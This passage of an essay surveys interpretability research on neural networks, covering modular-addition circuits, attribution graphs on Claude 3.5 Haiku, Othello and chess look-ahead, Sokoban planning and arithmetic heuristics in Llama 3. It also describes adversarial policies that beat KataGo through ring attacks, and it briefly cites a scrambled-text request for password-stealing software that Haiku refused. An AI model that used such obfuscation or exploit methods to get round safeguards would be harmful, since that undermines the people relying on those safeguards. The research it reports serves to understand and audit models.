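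But code isn't always enlightening. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method needed. Anyone can check that the method works, but it is a long list of coefficients that gives a reader about as much insight as Thompson's table. The approach also needs a problem that a computer can score automatically and a solution that fits in a program of reasonable length. Above all, the language model that generates the programs is as unreadable as any other. On the view that intelligence is the ability to find new solutions, the intelligence is still in the model's weights, even though people can read the programs it produces.

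### Networks with few connections

Engineers can also make the network itself easier to read. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training small language models in which almost all the weights were forced to be zero. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit connects to very few others, so a researcher has far fewer paths to follow.

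One task was to finish a piece of Python code with the right closing quotation mark, single or double. The researchers removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance, and what remained was small enough to describe in words. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, and another detects which kind of mark opened it. A later step copies that information to the end. Across a set of simple tasks, the parts needed for each task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

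Such networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. That is about the size of AlphaGo Zero's network, but leading language models have many thousands of times as many weights. The researchers could explain how a model closes a quotation, but they could only partly explain more complicated behaviour.

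### Skills with no short description

The main objection to the programme is that some skills may have no description short enough for anyone to read. Counting shows that short descriptions are not guaranteed. A table labelling each of Thompson's four million positions as won or not won could be filled in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways, but there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than a million bits. Almost no such table therefore has a description less than a quarter of its own length.

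Real skills differ from random labels, and in chess the laws of the game give the true labels a great deal of structure. The history of machine translation is more worrying for the programme, because engineers spent decades writing explicit translation rules and networks trained on examples then did much better. Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content would explain why.

A short description may also be useless, like the short program for perfect Go that would never finish a move. Michie and Ai's group both recognised that people can use a rule only if it is short enough to take in and quick enough to apply.

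Shapiro's layers give defenders of readable rules a partial answer, because nobody has to grasp the whole theory at once if each layer is small and its terms have meanings that people can learn. For skills where this fails, Michie and Johnston were willing to accept a weaker system that people could understand, and they suggested that society might one day refuse to certify important systems with impenetrable strategies. Giving up stronger systems could lead to deaths. Michie and Johnston themselves mentioned a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could save patients but gave no explanations, and doctors kept using it only because their superiors insisted.

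Rudin proposed that organisations introducing a black box for an important decision should have to report how accurate the best readable models are on the same task. For predicting arrests in Florida, the black box added almost no accuracy. For translation it would add a lot, and a hospital or court would then have to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth relying on a rule that nobody can criticise.

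## How far learned rules can be recovered from inside a network

Researchers may be able to work out and state the rules that a neural network has learned but can't state itself. If they could do this routinely, people who want a rule stated before anyone relies on it would have much less reason to avoid neural networks. So far, researchers have recovered nearly the whole rule from a few very small networks, but only fragments of rules from large language models.

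### Why a list of weights is not an explanation

A network with four units can represent six concepts by giving each concept its own pair of units, since four units form six pairs. The first and second units might stand for dogs, and the first and third for France. Each unit then helps represent three concepts. A researcher who watches only the first unit will see it respond to dogs, France and some third concept, and won't find anything they have in common. The arrangement works as long as two concepts seldom come up together. If all four units are active at once, any of three pairs of concepts could be the cause.

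Large networks appear to pack an enormous number of concepts into a smaller number of units, which researchers call superposition. They call a unit that responds to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. A single rule also draws on many units, so it is hard to learn much by examining one unit or weight at a time.

Even if every unit had one clear meaning, the full description might be too long for anyone to grasp. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code, which students understand, define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Training then produces millions of weights that nobody understands in the same way. Lillicrap and Kording argued that the difference is how far a skill can be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose.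 Nobody has found a comparably short way to judge a Go position at a glance, and any small set of rules for playing Go well leaves out much that would improve a player's game.

They also argued that the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. A network that knows such facts has to store them. Engineers couldn't readily shrink networks trained on a standard collection of photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't make sense of even those. Lillicrap and Kording concluded that, at least for now, we understand a network best through its design, its objective and its learning rule.

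The balloon argument doesn't explain Go. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and used no other outside information, so its short training program determines its weights, apart from some random numbers. But running that program takes days and doesn't show why the trained network ranks one move above another. People still lack a description of what the network learned that is both short and quick to use.

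Lillicrap and Kording accepted that someone may find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. They thought a useful one would let engineers write a strong Go network directly, without training it. The best reply is that a much less powerful language would still be valuable. We can understand how a library's catalogue works without reading the books. Similarly, if a model uses the same method to retrieve facts about balloons and bicycles, researchers can describe that method once without listing the facts. They would still have to check that the model works this way.

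### A network that adds on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually complete account of one learned rule. The network it studies takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. The network is a small transformer, the type used in language models. In a transformer, attention layers move information between positions in the text, and layers of ordinary units then process it. This one has 512 of these units and a little over 225,000 weights.

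Nanda and colleagues trained the network on right answers rather than reward, and they didn't give it a method. Each number was a separate symbol, so at the start the network had no information even that 6 comes after 5. The training data covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of those right while failing on the others, and it got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

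By then the network was using this method:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk ÷ 113 and k is a whole number, and the network represents that angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the two numbers according to these identities:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. It gives every possible answer c a score, which is highest when c is right:

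   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. It does this for five values of k and adds up the scores.

A clock face works the same way with 12 in place of 113, so each hour is 30 degrees. To add 10 and 3, the network would start with cos 300° = 0.5, sin 300° = −0.866, cos 90° = 0 and sin 90° = 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, the position of 1 o'clock. The answer 1 scores 0.866 × 0.866 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The answer 2 scores 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

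With 113 numbers in order around a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbour 0.998, so a tiny error could reverse their ranking. The five circles prevent this by spacing neighbouring numbers further apart. Consecutive numbers are 14/113 of the way round from each other on one circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If the circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, while the answer one higher scores about −2.

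Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. But a pattern can be present in a network without affecting its answers, so they tested the account by intervening in the network. They measured the results by the loss, which rises as the network gives less probability to the right answer. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

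| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activity of 433 units with the values from short formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the output scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Block the activity that feeds the five frequencies and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Removing the parts of the network that were essential according to the explanation made it do worse than chance, while removing the other parts slightly improved its performance. This is strong evidence that the explanation correctly describes how the network works. The researchers could also see that the method began to form after about 1,400 training passes, thousands of passes before the network's answers to new pairs showed any sign of it.

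The analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the network was tiny and mathematicians already had terms for everything it was doing.

### The same answers by another method

Later that year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that similar networks could use a different method. The researchers trained networks to add modulo 59. Networks with ordinary attention seemed to add angles, as Nanda's did, which the paper called the clock method. Networks whose attention was fixed to treat all positions equally also put numbers on circles, but then took the point halfway between the two inputs. The paper called this the pizza method, because the network has to work out which slice of the circle contains the halfway point.

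On a clock face, 12 + 1, 11 + 2 and 10 + 3 all come to 1 o'clock. The points halfway between those pairs all lie on the line from the centre towards half past twelve, so the line identifies the answer. But the further apart the two numbers are on the clock, the closer the halfway point is to the centre, where all the lines meet. The score for an answer c is therefore:

|cos(w(a − b) ÷ 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

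The clock method gives the right answer a score of 1 for all three sums. The pizza method gives it 0.97 for 12 + 1, 0.71 for 11 + 2 and 0.26 for 10 + 3. It fails completely for numbers opposite each other on the circle, such as 3 and 9. Networks make up for this by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in each circle's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

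Other researchers have since disputed that there are two methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks and found that both kinds combine the numbers in almost the same way, by something close to the pizza method. They also found the pizza pattern in a network that Zhong's group had published as an example of the clock. They concluded that the clock method is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, Nanda's group was correct about the circles and the final scores but wrong about how the network combines the two numbers. The finding about the circles looks secure, because *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found them.

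The same researchers had already argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), that the two methods are versions of a single, more abstract one. They compared it with an old theorem about remainders. Any number below 91 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each frequency in the network similarly narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer fits well with all the groups. On this account, two networks can follow the same rule but carry it out differently.

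Researchers who agree about most of the measurements can still disagree about what the rule is, partly because they describe it at different levels. This dispute was still going on almost three years after Nanda's paper, over one of the simplest tasks anyone has given a network.

It also shows that behaviour alone can reveal little about a rule. Someone could check all 3,481 sums modulo 59 and still not know whether a network adds angles, takes halfway points or looks up stored answers. For addition this hardly matters, because a network that passes every possible test is safe to use whatever its method. But the method does matter for a medical or legal system, because nobody can test it on every case it will be given.

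### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Nobody has taken a large language model apart as thoroughly as Nanda's network. The most detailed attempt of this kind in early 2025 was on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic had released the previous October. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method:

1. The researchers train a second network to reproduce what the model's layers of ordinary units produce. Its own units are called features, and there are far more of them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus λ times a measure of how active the features are, where λ is a number the researchers choose. The second part keeps most features inactive at any moment, so each one is more likely to stand for a single concept.
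2. They label features by looking at passages of text that make them active.
3. For one particular prompt, they put the features in place of the model's ordinary units. They copy the original attention patterns and add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the output matches the model's exactly.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. A feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6. The resulting network of contributions is called an attribution graph.
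5. They remove the parts with the least influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour. They then group related features by hand.

A graph made this way describes the substitute, so the researchers test it by intervening in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore works out the state as a step towards its answer,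 although the graph also contained a shortcut that skipped this step.

Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features for Haiku. They estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The published examples are all successes, so they make the method look more reliable than it is.

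According to Anthropic, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, and each graph explains the choice of one token. At three hours per graph, explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

### What the graphs leave out

The method's biggest gap is that it copies the attention patterns without explaining them, so it shows what information moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because features for the correct option were active at B, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

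Error nodes are another gap, because nobody can interpret them or trace what caused them. When the input is unusual, they can hide the whole explanation. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled capitals and misspellings, and Haiku refused. Nearly every node for the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't tell what triggered the refusal. The method may therefore work worst on the prompts auditors most need to understand, since people who want to misuse a model often write prompts like this one.

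A feature can also matter because it is inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model makes up facts about a person, researchers need to know what suppressed those features, but a graph normally shows only active features. They found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

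The features may not match the concepts people have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them, but found none. The model had many features for saying "during" in particular contexts, and the larger the set of features, the more specific they became. The researchers also mislabelled features in simple addition, where they could check every case and see their mistakes. They expected to do worse with something as subtle as the different reasons for refusing a request.

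Finally, the substitute may get the same results in a different way, as the clock and pizza networks supposedly did. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the ordinary units in a small research model with features, without adding error nodes. On a test that left out the easiest cases, this substitute chose the same next token as the original model about half the time. They also made matching changes to activity in the original model and in a substitute with error nodes. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer.

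These gaps make a failed search hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku often chose a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it, but they found signs of this in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned with concepts that none of the 30 million features captured.

### Where the methods stood in late 2026

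Several research groups have since rebuilt the tools for making attribution graphs. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, describes free versions that work on open models with roughly one to four billion weights. Researchers outside the large companies can therefore check the method, though on models much smaller than the leading ones.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the main problems remain unsolved. Methods detailed enough to trace a computation can need impractical amounts of computing on the largest models, while methods that need less computing, such as probes, give only a coarse picture. Many features may have no effect on what the model does. Researchers also lack agreed standards for comparing explanations, so it is hard to tell how fast the field is improving.

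Newer language model designs have made learned rules harder to recover. Many current models use a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each piece of information to a few of the small networks, or experts, in a layer, sometimes out of 256 or more. If a researcher changes the activity in one layer, the routers in later layers may send information to different experts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the change from the effect of the new route.

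Researchers have also concentrated on concepts that people already have names for, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A network may use others that are just as consistent but have no natural description in words, and rules learned from reward are especially likely to involve them. These concepts are harder to recover than ones like Dallas and Texas.

### Whether to aim for full recovery

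Researchers have good reasons to expect further progress. They have complete access to the networks they study, and their tools have improved quickly. By mid-2024 they could extract features from models with billions of weights, whereas a decade earlier they had mostly inspected individual units by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the remaining limits open challenges, not fundamental barriers. Ameisen and colleagues expected better substitutes to explain more behaviour, either through steady improvement or through a completely different way of dividing up a network. The need for hours of human work is probably the easiest limit to remove, because AI systems could do much of the labelling and tracing. Engineers can also build networks that are easier to read, as Gao's group did with sparse ones, although these need much more computing.

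More progress may not lead to a complete account, and some researchers think it would be a mistake to wait for one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a "complete understanding" trap, in which developers delay useful systems while they wait for an explanation that may never be practical. Partial understanding and good safeguards might be enough for ordinary uses, with stricter requirements for high-stakes ones. The dispute over modular addition is another reason to doubt that a complete account is possible, because a network may not have a single correct description.

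Recovering everything a large language model has learned seems the wrong goal. Most of it is probably more like the facts about balloons than the identities for adding angles, and nobody needs to read it all. It makes more sense to ask a particular question, such as whether a model works out the state before it names the capital, and to test the answer by intervening in the model.

Partial recovery gives much better evidence that a model does something than that it doesn't. The California experiment is good evidence that Haiku uses a representation of the state. If researchers searched a medical model's features and found no sign that it used patients' race, the model might still use it through attention, error nodes or a combination of features that nobody had thought to label. A hospital that needs to rule this out would need other evidence.

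## Whether trained systems learn general methods or many special cases

What a network has learned determines how much of it anyone could ever describe. Training might produce one general method, like the one based on circles that Nanda's network used for addition, or thousands of narrow rules that together cover most of the training data.

A collection of narrow rules looks less like intelligence than a general method does because it is closer to Block's look-up machine, although each rule still covers many cases. It is also harder to audit. An auditor who knows a network's general method can work out what the network will do in a new situation. If the network has ten thousand narrow rules instead, she has to find out where each one applies, how they combine, and what happens when none applies.

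A general method should keep working on cases far from the training data, and the same few parts of the network should carry it out each time. If researchers change one of those parts, behaviour should change across many cases in ways that follow from the method. Any one of these signs can mislead. A large enough set of narrow rules may work well beyond the training data, and a sound method may fail on a problem too large for the network to work through.

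### A board inside a text predictor

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. A player therefore needs to know the discs' colours to tell which moves are legal.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on transcripts of 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was written as one of 60 symbols, one for each square that starts empty. The network never saw a board, and nothing told it which squares were neighbours. It learned by predicting the next symbol, not from reward. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% afterwards. The error rate was still only 0.02% when they left out every training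 game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activity. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To find out whether the network used this information, they altered its activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the moves legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left its activity alone. It did equally well on boards that no legal game could produce. Nothing like these boards was in the training data, so this result is good evidence of a general method.

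These probes had to be fairly complicated because simple ones got more than 20% of squares wrong, but a complicated probe might do some of the calculation itself. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and two other researchers found why the simple probes had failed. The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the labels swap after every move. Simple probes worked once they were looking for "mine" and "yours", and the researchers could change the network's record of the board by adding and subtracting lists of numbers.

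*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that later studies support a two-step account, in which the network first updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to work out the legal moves.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program based on the ideas in AlphaZero. It normally searches through future moves, but its network can also choose a move from the current position without searching. Playing this way, the network has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network looks ahead internally.

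The researchers started from 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A player who foresees the checkmate has a reason to consider h4 before moving the knight. The network represents each square separately, so they could test whether it also depended on h4.

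The researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they copied the network's activity for one square at a time from the changed position into the original. Copying the activity for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the chance of the right first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the equivalent fall was from 50% to about 37%.

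The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the square of the future move back to the square of the present one. This connection is a single number, one of about 1.5 million similar numbers, and setting it to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy.

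This shows that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose puzzles that were hard to solve any other way. The network had also learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's search, which pushed it strongly toward looking ahead. It still had to learn its own way of doing so, because its training data included only those results and not the lines of play behind them.

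Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network considers alternative lines and looks ahead as far as the player's fourth move, although the evidence for the fourth move is weak. The parts of the network involved vary with the type of position. The connection that Jenner's group found matters a lot when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and much less in other patterns. The network may therefore have several specialised ways of looking ahead.

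### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game purely from reward, across 250 million moves. Nobody had given it a search procedure or any examples of planning.

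The researchers trained a probe to read whether the network would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. The readings mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the grid. The network processes the same board several times before each move, so the researchers could watch the routes develop. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed course after running into a wall. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps at the start, its plans improved.

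They also built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short route or a long one. The network normally took the short one. They then added activity that the probe associated with never stepping on the short route and with turning onto the long one. The network then solved the puzzle by the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on which layer they changed. Random changes of the same size worked in about 30% of trials. Redirecting boxes succeeded in 56% to 81% of trials.

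Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. For each direction, the network keeps several grids of numbers, and a high number on a square means a box there will go that way. A small set of weights extends a route by one square at a time. Walls put negative numbers on the grid, which the same weights carry back along the route, erasing its last few steps and leaving room for another route.

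Taufeeque and colleagues used this explanation to design a test. The network had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, and they reasoned that long routes faded before they were complete. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a level on a forty-by-forty board. One level is limited evidence, but the change would have been hard to choose without understanding the method.

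Some of this generality came from the engineers, who chose a type of network that applies the same weights at every square. The network therefore didn't have to learn how pushing a box works separately for each part of the board. The account is also incomplete, because the researchers could find no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 grids. Even so, this is the best evidence that trial and error alone can produce a general method, because the network had no search to imitate and no human text to learn from.

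### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Children learn a general method for subtraction at school, and a language model might use one too. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models released between 2021 and 2024, mainly Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights. They gave the models short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" and looked for the units that made the right answer more likely.

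Only about 1.5% of the units in the later layers mattered much, and most of these responded to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as the first number being even. One was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range more likely. When the answer was 158, no single unit computed that exact number.

An invented example shows how such rules can still give an exact answer. Suppose one unit adds a little support to numbers from 150 to 180, another to numbers ending in 8, and a third to numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The first two both support 158, 168 and 178, but the third supports only 158 of these, so 158 gets the most support.

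The researchers sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation into patterns like these. They then removed all the units for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that fitted the pattern, and by less on other sums. Removing the units for several patterns that fitted the same sum reduced accuracy much more. The sums a model got wrong had slightly more applicable units than the ones it got right, so a shortage of rules didn't cause the errors. But those units gave the correct answer a little less support in total.

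Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and placed it between memorising answers and using an algorithm. The boundary isn't very sharp. Nanda's network also adds up several partial answers, but they all come from the same formula, whereas no one has found a common formula behind Llama's rules. Nikankin and colleagues also mention another group's finding that an Othello network computes legal moves with many heuristics. That network could therefore have a general representation of the board but use many narrow rules to read it.

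The result may not apply to every model. Llama 3 treats each number up to 1,000 as one symbol, so it can't easily use the school method, which works digit by digit. In the experiment, it also had to answer immediately, without writing out its steps. A current model can write out the steps in its chain of thought, and it might then follow a general method even if it does each small step with heuristics.

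### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of force that also applies to problems Kepler's rules don't cover:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter.

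Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer could make the same advance. They trained it to predict planets' positions in ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. Then they trained it further on examples of the force acting on each planet. A model that had already learned Newton's law in some form should pick this up easily, but its force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to summarise these predictions for five samples of solar systems, and got a different formula each time. One was:

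F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

This makes the force depend on one mass and not on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law for every sample.

The strange formulas are weak evidence about how the network predicts orbits, because they summarise its mistakes on a new task and nobody found them inside the network. It might also use a general geometrical method, like Kepler's, that doesn't involve force. Another of the paper's tests is more convincing. The researchers trained the network briefly on 100 small tasks whose answers depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave different answers for planets in nearly the same state and similar answers for planets in very different states, so what it had learned about orbits was little help with other tasks.

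They ran a similar test on Othello. After a little training on a new task, a network that relies on the board should respond the same way to any two games that lead to the same position. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71, on a scale where 0 is no agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Trained networks tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still drew a board with the right legal moves.

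This is consistent with the findings of Li's group. Their interventions showed that an Othello network uses its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves, while Vafa and colleagues showed that such networks don't readily use that representation for anything else. A network can therefore learn a method that is general within one task but of little use outside it.

### Go programs that misjudge rings of stones

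KataGo is a free Go program that learns from self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero and is far stronger than any professional player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The attacker started from random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

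The first attacker exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching, but the researchers stopped it completely by forbidding KataGo to pass in such positions. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired version, which found a much more serious weakness.

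In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker built a small group and let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounded the ring. A human player would have seen the danger and could easily have saved the ring, but KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until very late in the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

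The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. Search made it harder to beat, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million simulations per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker played Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs.

People could use the method too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have used the method against several more programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

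In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a version that searched only a little, but it began winning again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and tried a more thorough defence, in which KataGo and the attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table shows how often attacks on rings succeeded.

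| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds, against the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
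| After nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |

The new attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing that went into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of network, and ring attacks beat it too. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo kept giving away two stones for no good reason. The newest version they tested dates from May 2024, so later ones may be harder to beat.

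The failed defences are better evidence than the original defeat that KataGo learned special cases. If it had learned a general method with one mistake in it, correcting that mistake should have protected every ring. KataGo learned to save the kinds of ring it had practised with, but it went on losing others that differed in size or in the shape of the group inside, differences that seem slight to a person. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. If so, this is a weakness of trial and error in general, since a learner gets no information about mistakes that its practice never exposes.

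### When caution overrules a general method

Recent work on the chess network Leela shows general methods and narrow habits competing within one network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines the move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move and the final layer replaced it with a wrong one. The paper calls these "forgotten puzzles", and nearly half of them ended in checkmate.

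They repeated the tests of Jenner's group on 8,648 forgotten puzzles and found that look-ahead was working much as usual. The network's activity still contained the future move, and interfering with it still affected the chance of the right first move. But 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually ranked a quiet move higher, although its separate estimate of who would win favoured the right move in 97% of cases.

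Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general habit of caution was overriding the network's calculation. They tested this by changing the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, a similar change led the network to solve 519 that it had missed and fail 129 that it had solved, so the caution sometimes helped.

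The training objective doesn't seem to be the problem. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93% of its simulations on the right move. Positions like these probably never came up in training, so the network never learned to make exceptions to a habit that works well in normal games.

### What a mixture means for the four positions

People who count skill as intelligence can accept most of this. Hanson always expected capable minds to contain many particular methods, and a model that subtracts with a bag of heuristics can still get the right answer. But people who hold this view need to specify which situations the skill should cover. KataGo beats the best professionals and loses to a program that amateurs can beat, so a single rating can't describe how good it is.

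Chollet's view has more support. Vafa's test is close to what Chollet wanted to measure, because it shows how well a network learns something new from a few examples, and networks that were excellent at their original task did badly on it. KataGo's slow progress against ring attacks also suggests that a system can be very skilled and still learn inefficiently. The Sokoban network is harder to reconcile with his view. Trained only by reward, it learned a compact way of making plans that it can apply to puzzles it has never seen, which seems closer to storing intelligence than to storing answers.

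Chess masters and Reber's volunteers seem to rely on fragments too, which supports the view that people ordinarily have skills they can't put into words. A machine that relies on many special cases may therefore still be intelligent, but we shouldn't trust it as we would trust a person, because its gaps are in places where we wouldn't think to look. For example, a person who had lost one ring of stones would watch out for the next, whatever shape was inside it.

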